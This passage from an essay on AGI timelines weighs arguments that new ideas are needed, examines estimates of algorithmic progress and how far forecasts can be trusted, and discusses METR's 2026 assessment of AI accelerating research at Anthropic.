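LeCun also thinks AI needs hierarchical planning. Someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris tomorrow can't plan the trip as a sequence of muscle movements. They decide to go to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires leaving the building, and they work out the details of each step when they get to it. LeCun argues that a language model, which produces one token after another, has no good way to learn those levels for itself or to test a plan against predicted consequences. Reasoning models weaken this claim because they write and revise plans, though mostly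 in words.

LeCun has not softened his view, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models. His objection matters more for a robot that clears a kitchen, which needs to predict how objects behave, than for an AI system that does research using code, text and experimental results.

### One or two breakthroughs, or a decade of work

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a milder position. He has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs about as important as the transformer, and in January 2026 he still gave roughly even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, an article that collects researchers' remarks on whether AI needs better algorithms, quotes him as saying that half of his company's effort goes into scaling and half into new ideas. It also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "it's hard to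 know what we need".

Andrej Karpathy, also a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a longer estimate in October 2025 without pointing to any single missing principle. He told Patel that this would be the "decade of agents", in response to people in the industry who had been calling 2025 the year of agents. Agents still couldn't remember what a user had told them, were poor at operating a computer, and lacked several other things an employee needs. He thought all of these problems could be solved, but after years of watching AI projects, he expected it to take about ten years.

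Part of Karpathy's list changed much faster than that. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically worked since. He did not withdraw the ten-year estimate, and programming is where one would expect agents to work first. Still, only four months earlier he had said that agents were not good enough for much of his own programming.

### Do the known ideas form a complete set?

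Supporters of scaling can suggest a workaround for each missing piece, such as longer context for continual learning or more video for world models. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) doesn't depend on identifying the missing piece. The work is a long written debate with Abram Demski, a fellow AI alignment researcher, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a less than 4% chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies will lead to AGI by 2030.

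Benson-Tilsen and Demski both mean something stronger than an AI that matches a capable office worker. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as something that affects the world on a very large scale the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out. Demski prefers the term artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning a system that can do almost anything better than people can.

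Benson-Tilsen's argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence probably depends on several ideas about how to learn and think.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. Nobody has strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
4. So people should admit that they know little about how much is left, although recent progress is some reason to expect less.
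5. Someone who knows so little should spread their probability over a long period.

The third step is controversial because recent progress looks like the evidence that Benson-Tilsen says is lacking. He replies with an analogy. If the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, someone who extends the trend will predict that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only because people invented engines. A technology can keep improving for a long time even though each set of ideas behind it eventually stops producing improvements.

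He also thinks most people had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to hold a fluent conversation. When language models began to do so, people concluded that AI was further along than they had thought. In his view, they should also have concluded that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than they had assumed.

Demski compares AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water was an inch deep for years and is now several feet deep, so it is reasonable to worry about a flood even without knowing the dam's height. Benson-Tilsen answers that the level rose because someone opened another dam upstream, and that dam is now fully open. The upstream water stands for human writing. Models improved quickly by training on it, but it mostly records finished ideas. Writers leave out their false starts and the small hunches that led them to abandon an approach, and very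 few mathematicians have tried to describe how they make discoveries. Training on this writing may therefore not teach a model how to make discoveries.

#### Demski's replies

Demski concedes that the language models of 2025 did badly on new kinds of problems, needed far more data than people do, and made much less use of their knowledge than a person who knew as much would. He also gives up one of his own arguments, that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level, because a model that learns from human writing might well stop there.

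But Demski says developers have already raised that ceiling twice. A model that only imitates text can't be expected to do better than the people who wrote it. Once developers trained models on people's ratings, as they did for ChatGPT in 2022, the limit became what people can recognise as a good answer. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the limit has been what a program can check, which may lie far above human performance. He expects more changes of this kind. That is a reason to expect progress, but it also implies that new methods are necessary.

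Demski doubts that poor sample efficiency is built into the transformer. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. With some changes to the design and more passes over the same data, transformers reached about the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far below a modern model. Demski answered that if transformers were fundamentally unable to learn efficiently, they should not have reached even GPT-2's level, and that the researchers had small budgets. The result counts against the claim that transformers cannot learn efficiently at all, but it doesn't show whether the same approach would work at the level of a current model.

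Mateusz, who had attended an earlier live debate between the two, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. Demski could propose a fix for each weakness that anyone named, but he should expect further weaknesses that nobody had thought of. Demski accepted the comparison but argued that it supports his view, because researchers who fail to improve a model can try again, and they don't have to fix every weakness themselves if AI becomes good enough to take over the work.

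Benson-Tilsen thinks extra time and labour help much less with the ideas that matter than with routine work. He says most researchers never have such an idea and a lucky one has one, so making the routine work ten times faster won't produce ten times as many. He adds that the leading companies aren't looking for them. Demski replies that fields differ. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten times faster by sitting down and working on it, and AI seems closer to that case because researchers can test an idea by trying it.

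Demski also points out that a version of the second step would have implied that bridges were a long way off. A reader commenting on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* defended Benson-Tilsen by arguing that for most of the time before bridges existed, they were a long way off. That's true, but for most of that time nobody was trying to build one, whereas thousands of well-funded researchers are now trying to build AGI.

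Benson-Tilsen's argument works well against anyone who extrapolates a rising trend to a confident date, but it doesn't justify his own figure of below 4%. Someone who knows little about how many ideas are missing should leave some room for the possibility that only one is, or none. He seems to recognise this, since he tells Demski that an estimate of 15% would not have seemed so strange to him, though he would still have argued with it.

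### What the AAAI survey asked

The most commonly cited statistic for this view comes from a survey of 475 people. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published it in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The report also lists gaps: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning, and interaction with the physical world.

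Journalists often presented the survey question as narrower than it was. TechSpot said it was about adding computing power and data to current models, and Fortune put it next to LeCun's remark about language models. The question was about "current AI approaches" in general. Respondents had to decide whether that included reasoning models, which were only months old, or agents with tools and notes.

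The question also didn't cover when AGI would arrive. Sutskever could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected a human-like learner by 2030. So could anyone who thinks AGI needs one more idea and expects someone to have it next year. The 76% is good evidence that most of these researchers rejected the strong scaling hypothesis, but weak evidence that they expected AGI to be far away.

The respondents were not representative of the people who build frontier models. About two thirds worked in universities, and The Decoder reports that more than 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning heavily reliant on explicit rules and logic. The leading models take almost the opposite approach. AAAI (2025) also describes how the field learned to avoid speculating about the future when funding collapsed several times after researchers had promised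 too much. However, academics have a smaller financial stake in the answer than laboratory executives do.

In December 2025, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* announced a video discussion in which members of the report team returned to AGI. A newer survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) addresses the question only indirectly. It asked 350 experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, and 46% expected only a few actors while 54% expected dozens. CFR thinks the split is probably between experts who expect scaling laws to hold and keep frontier models expensive and those who expect breakthroughs to make them cheap. However, a breakthrough that lowers costs isn't necessarily one that AGI requires.

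The AAAI figure is nearly two years old, and METR's time horizons have grown many times over since then. Some of the 475 respondents have probably changed their minds. It would be useful to know how many, and whether they now count the methods behind that progress as "current approaches".

### Earlier lists got shorter

The main reply to these critics is that language models have kept gaining abilities that earlier critics listed as missing. In January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" that learned only from text would never know it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. Chollet's original puzzles stayed difficult for longer, until a reasoning model could solve them. Demski recalls that models used to lag in physical common sense, as measured by the HellaSwag benchmark,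 but had nearly perfect scores by 2025.

One reader of the Benson-Tilsen debate thought in 2025 that language models were "really, really bad at agency" and said they would give short timelines a probability of at least 75% if that changed. Another reader asked whether it would count as a change if an AI often finished messy, week-long software tasks and checked back with the person who had set them. The leading models now come close to that length on METR's tasks, but those tasks are too tidy to test how the models handle messy work.

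Critics can fairly say that the lists got shorter because researchers kept adding to the methods. *AGI, ASI, A*I* recalls that some researchers felt something more was needed around the release of GPT-4, and that reasoning models and tool use followed. It asks where AI would be if everyone had decided three years ago that nothing more was needed. As with MATH, the dispute is over whether such additions count as new ideas.

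The items that disappeared tend to be failures on a particular kind of question, which developers can turn into a benchmark, and developers are very good at raising benchmark scores. The two oldest complaints haven't changed with each new model, so Demski is unfair to them when he accuses critics of treating whatever AI hasn't done yet as fundamental. Chollet was writing about the efficiency of learning in 2019, a year before GPT-3, and people were trying to stop neural networks from forgetting old skills long before that. Developers have mostly worked around both problems with more data and better notes.

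Benson-Tilsen made testable predictions. He said that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, or do insightful science on their own. AI systems have since proved very hard theorems, which makes both predictions look less likely to hold, although proving a conjecture that someone else posed is different from inventing a concept. He also predicted that no language model would match those of the time with 300 times less training data. That prediction is directly about sample efficiency, and a laboratory could settle it without agreeing with him about what creativity is.

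## The view that new ideas are needed but arrive at a predictable rate

A forecaster can agree with Sutskever that AI still needs new ideas and also extrapolate from past trends. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year but can estimate how many will. Similarly, nobody can foresee a particular discovery in AI, but thousands of researchers keep testing ideas, some of which work, and the gains may add up to a steady trend.

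The usual example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Chip engineers needed a long series of inventions to maintain that pace. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1975 didn't have to know what the inventions would be.

Many uncertain projects can produce a predictable total. Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers test 400 ideas a year, each idea has a one-in-twenty chance of working, and each success makes training 5% more efficient. In an average year 20 ideas work, and together they make training about 2.7 times as efficient. In roughly 70% of years the number of successes falls between 16 and 24, with efficiency growing by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, and over a decade the good and bad years mostly even out.

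Forecasting from the past average works only if the ideas are numerous and small. If most of the gain comes from one idea a decade, a typical year brings almost nothing, and the past average is a poor guide to the next few years. The forecast also requires that researchers can keep finding ideas at the same rate.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of its speed. They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and had enough detail to use about 231 models. They started from a scaling law in which a model's error L depends on its number of weights, N, and the amount of training text, D:

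L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods increase a model's effective size and training data by constant percentages each year, so that after t years a model with N weights trained on D words performs like one with N·e^(gt) weights trained on D·e^(ht) words. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^((g+h)t), and the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

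In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a reduction by a factor of around 22,000, while the physical compute used in training runs grew by a factor of about a million. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observe a reduction that large, and that their method can't separate better algorithms from better data.

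The formula assumes a constant rate, so a good fit is only weak evidence that progress was steady. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in speed by comparing progress before and after various dates. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer. For other dates the difference was usually small, but they had too little data to rule out modest changes.

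Newer estimates are mostly higher and no more precise. Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 work, lists several in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated a saving of about 3 times a year. Ho and other colleagues estimated 6 times a year with their main method and 20 with an alternative. Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

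One common method is to compare models with similar scores and measure how quickly the training compute they use falls over time. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

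Statistical fits have a different problem. Ho's 2024 calculation assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can confuse the effects of the two. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks growth of several times a year is plausible, partly because different approaches support that rate. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same training compute but scores far better on a test of general knowledge. The comparison suggests a saving of 2 to 5 times a year.

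### Adding up effective compute

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends to forecast effective compute. Hardware improvements have increased compute per dollar by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade, and they estimate that better algorithms add a factor of 3. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10 times a year. This is the same rate that Aschenbrenner used. Genewein and colleagues attribute the algorithmic part largely to many incremental changes, and much less to breakthroughs like the transformer. That is the main claim of people who think ideas arrive predictably.

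The total is very sensitive to the algorithmic estimate. With Ho's newer figure of sixfold a year, effective compute would grow more than 22-fold a year. The total also depends on spending, which is a business decision. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. This assumes algorithms would improve just as quickly without larger training runs.

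### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They model the natural logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves the technology behind where it would otherwise have been, even if later years are normal.

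A forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock (its standard deviation), the variance of the forecast error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a small error in the slope takes the forecast further off every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the past record.

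Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, hard disks, polystyrene and Japanese beer. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous six years of costs, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and the predicted uncertainty matched the actual errors well once they allowed for this by carrying 0.63 of each year's shock over into the next.

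Their example is the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record (m). A forecast from 2013 to 2030 has a horizon τ of 17 years, so τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8. The standard deviation of the error is 0.15 times the square root of 25.8, or 0.76, and allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to about 1.03. The method forecasts a fall from $0.82 per watt to about $0.15, which is a fall of 1.7 in the logarithm of the price. The price would fail to fall only if the error were at least 1.65 or so standard deviations, which has a probability of around 5%.

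The same method gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in AI. A halving time of 8.4 months corresponds to a drift of about 1 a year, and Ho and colleagues had 11 years of data. Nobody has a yearly record good enough to measure K, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuate more, and one of their fitted curves gives a K of about 0.5 at AI's rate of improvement. With that K, the central forecast for five years ahead is roughly a 140-fold saving in compute, with a two-in-three chance that the saving is between about 25-fold and 800-fold. Their other curve gives a larger K and a much wider range.

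Farmer and Lafond's evidence is somewhat too favourable to trends. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop. Even among the 53 technologies they kept, progress more than a decade ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast.

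### A few large ideas or many small ones

The best evidence against a steady flow of small ideas comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a small modern transformer 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of network that most language researchers used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement.

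They then compared the two designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, they estimate that an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between model size and data, contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All the other innovations they counted contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times.

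Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from their logarithms. The transformer then accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about 20% of all algorithmic gains to the transformer. They assumed that it lowers error by a fixed proportion, which implies a gain of about 7 times at almost any scale.

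If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one discovery can look like years of steady invention. The transformer's advantage over older designs increases with compute, and the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the advantage grew even when nobody was finding anything new. The measured rate also depends on the comparison. They imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same further improvement, a mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

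A forecaster can still extend the trend in this case, but only while compute keeps growing. The three factors that Genewein and colleagues multiply would no longer be independent, and a slowdown in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Past data may not reveal this in advance, because when two inputs have grown together for years, it is hard to tell which one drives progress until one of them stops growing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

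There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the 88%. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the results had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers, and similar effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The work also stops at 2023. Ho notes that capabilities have since improved during a year when training compute grew little, which scale-dependent inventions can't easily explain. He thinks better data is a more likely reason.

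#### The role of data

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress came from data. Patel and Han later tested this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models with combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

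This result partly supports the idea of steady progress. Improving data mostly means trying different filters and mixtures and keeping what works, which can yield regular small gains. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, and people can improve a fixed stock of text only up to a point. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which developers hope will extend the supply.

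The joint gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. New data and new recipes together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12 times and 3.7 times gives about 44. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall. Anyone who multiplies gains measured one at a time, including a laboratory combining its own compute multipliers, is therefore likely to overestimate the total.

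Patel and Han's yearly rate is far below Ho's estimates. They give several reasons, including that their models were too small to benefit from some innovations and that the recipes and collections they chose may not have been each year's best. They also think model research mattered less for saving compute than for making huge training runs possible, since large runs tend to become unstable or exceed available memory. A measure based on compute saved at a small scale doesn't capture that contribution.

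### How often long trends break

Even a trend with a long record can break. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts examined 38 technology trends for sudden jumps ahead of the past trend. In 12 of them (32%), at least one advance clearly departed from the earlier pattern and brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Such jumps made up an average of 14% of all progress in a trend.

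Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden jump in technology. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power for the same weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, cut the time for a short message from over a week to hours.

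The 32% is an upper bound because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8%.

Some trends stayed smooth through major inventions. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none in telecommunications performance from 1840 to 2015, although engineers replaced the underlying technology several times, and none in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet was not a jump of that size in image recognition either, though only two earlier years of competition results were available for comparison. These cases show that a discovery can be important without breaking the trend, and people who extrapolate AI progress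 rely on that being possible.

For a long forecast, a lasting change in the rate of progress can matter more than a one-time jump. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but it rose by 5.7 degrees a year after researchers found a new family of materials in 1986 and 1987. Experts had no reason to expect this, because the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Reasoning models may have sped up AI progress in a similar way in 2024.

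Other breaks are easier to foresee. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean unpowered for most of its flight. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have predicted a jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic once rockets had the range. An AI forecaster can look for similar thresholds, such as the reliability an agent needs to finish a long job unsupervised.

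AI Impacts counted sudden advances but not stalls, which matter just as much when extrapolating a trend. Grace notes that after the tallest Egyptian pyramid, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years. Even Moore's law has slowed. Hennessy (2026) reports in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between chip generations is increasing, and that the industry's shared plan for developing chips ended about ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard to continue. Compute per dollar has kept improving, partly because engineers now design chips for particular kinds of work. The trend in a broad measure can therefore continue after progress slows in one of the technologies behind it.

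### Ideas may get harder to find

A steady trend can require a steep rise in research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one contributes. They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that each researcher's contribution falls by about 6.8% a year. At that rate of decline, the industry has to double its research workforce about every ten years to keep Moore's law going.

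Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the need for more researchers is hardly surprising. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", because nothing guarantees that a constant number of people will produce exponential growth. But it doesn't help a forecaster who is extending an exponential, since the trend still depends on someone supplying the extra researchers.

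An 18-fold increase over 25 doublings means each doubling took about 12% more researchers than the one before. If AI followed the same pattern, doubling efficiency every 8.4 months would require the research workforce to grow by about 18% a year. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, it would have to grow by nearly 50% a year. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether AI ideas get harder to find at the same rate as chip ideas.

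One reply is that the chip industry found enough researchers for decades because better chips made enough money to pay for them. AI companies have a similar incentive, and the supply of compute for experiments has grown even faster than the number of researchers would need to grow. AI systems may also do some of the research. However, Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress. If so, progress could continue at the same rate while machines do much more of the work.

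### An average doesn't include every idea

If the trend continues, it can be used to predict how cheap today's abilities will become. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year, a task that costs $1 billion now will cost about $250,000 in six years. This doesn't require any particular discovery, because any method that saves enough compute will do.

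The ideas that Sutskever and Benson-Tilsen think are missing can't replace one another so easily. A hundred improvements to data filtering wouldn't necessarily let a model learn on the job. A forecaster who knows the average rate of algorithmic progress still can't say when continual learning will be solved, just as an insurer who can predict the number of fires in a city can't say when a particular house will burn.

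People who expect steady progress can answer that AGI may not require any one discovery. There may be several routes to continual learning, and enough gains elsewhere may make up for not having it. The more routes there are, the more useful the average rate of past progress is for forecasting. But the efficiency record can't show how many there are, because it measures how much compute developers need to match performance that some model has already reached.

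## The view that AI will do the remaining research

Forecasts that extrapolate from past rates of progress assume that people will keep doing the research. Many forecasters now expect AI systems to take it over. If that happens, the number of missing ideas matters much less, because a company could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher to look for those ideas at once. The forecast then depends mainly on when AI will be able to do AI research and how much it will speed up the work.

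*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) states that, if trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that some economic models predict many years of progress would then take only months.

This view still depends on existing methods being good enough to build the first AI researcher. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that they would be, but nobody could test the claim then. The first detailed evidence came from a frontier laboratory in autumn 2026.

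### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

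METR also saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to a list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

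METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

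The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Their scores continue along the steeper line, which makes it harder to believe that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI working alone could not yet add anything highly significant to the parts of training that matter most, although staff reported "signs of life". So far, then, AI has mostly sped up human researchers rather than replaced them.

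METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers.

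Outsiders can therefore check the rough size of the speed-up against benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR about the cause, and there are reasons both for trust and for some caution. METR disclosed that a member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

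Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, although its public wording obscured this. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed their early warning threshold.

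The result surprised people who had studied the question closely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### A rival explanation

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

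This would help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since OpenAI had already sped up during much of METR's baseline period. It also weakens one argument for crediting AI, that the faster pace has lasted, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too.

METR had evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and it already allowed for non-AI causes in late 2025. The two explanations also imply different future rates. If reinforcement learning caused a one-time speedup, Anthropic should continue at about twice its old rate. If the cause is AI assistance that is still improving, the rate should keep rising in 2027.

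### How much faster researchers work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures the amount of work rather than its importance, so the 26% could consist mostly of tasks that matter little to the final model. METR found that AI makes no highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, which suggests that much of the 26% is work of this kind.

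Output is easier to count than leadership but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. An eightfold increase could mean that AI made coding enormously faster but researchers soon ran out of useful code to write, or that coding became moderately faster and researchers found many uses for code that took less effort to write.

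Experiments avoid some of these problems, but they have become hard to run. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR then recruited a larger group, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the new data. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

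A trial can keep such people by giving everyone AI and varying which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

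The 1.8 figure measures the gain from one model to a newer one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the task suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time a script and immediately show whether a change helped. The pilot supports the claim that better models make some research work much faster, but it can't show how much they would speed up a whole research programme.

#### From faster progress to faster researchers

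Cotra estimates the speed-up for researchers by working backwards from METR's result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each normally supplies half of the growth and training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

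For finding better methods, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in the form

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

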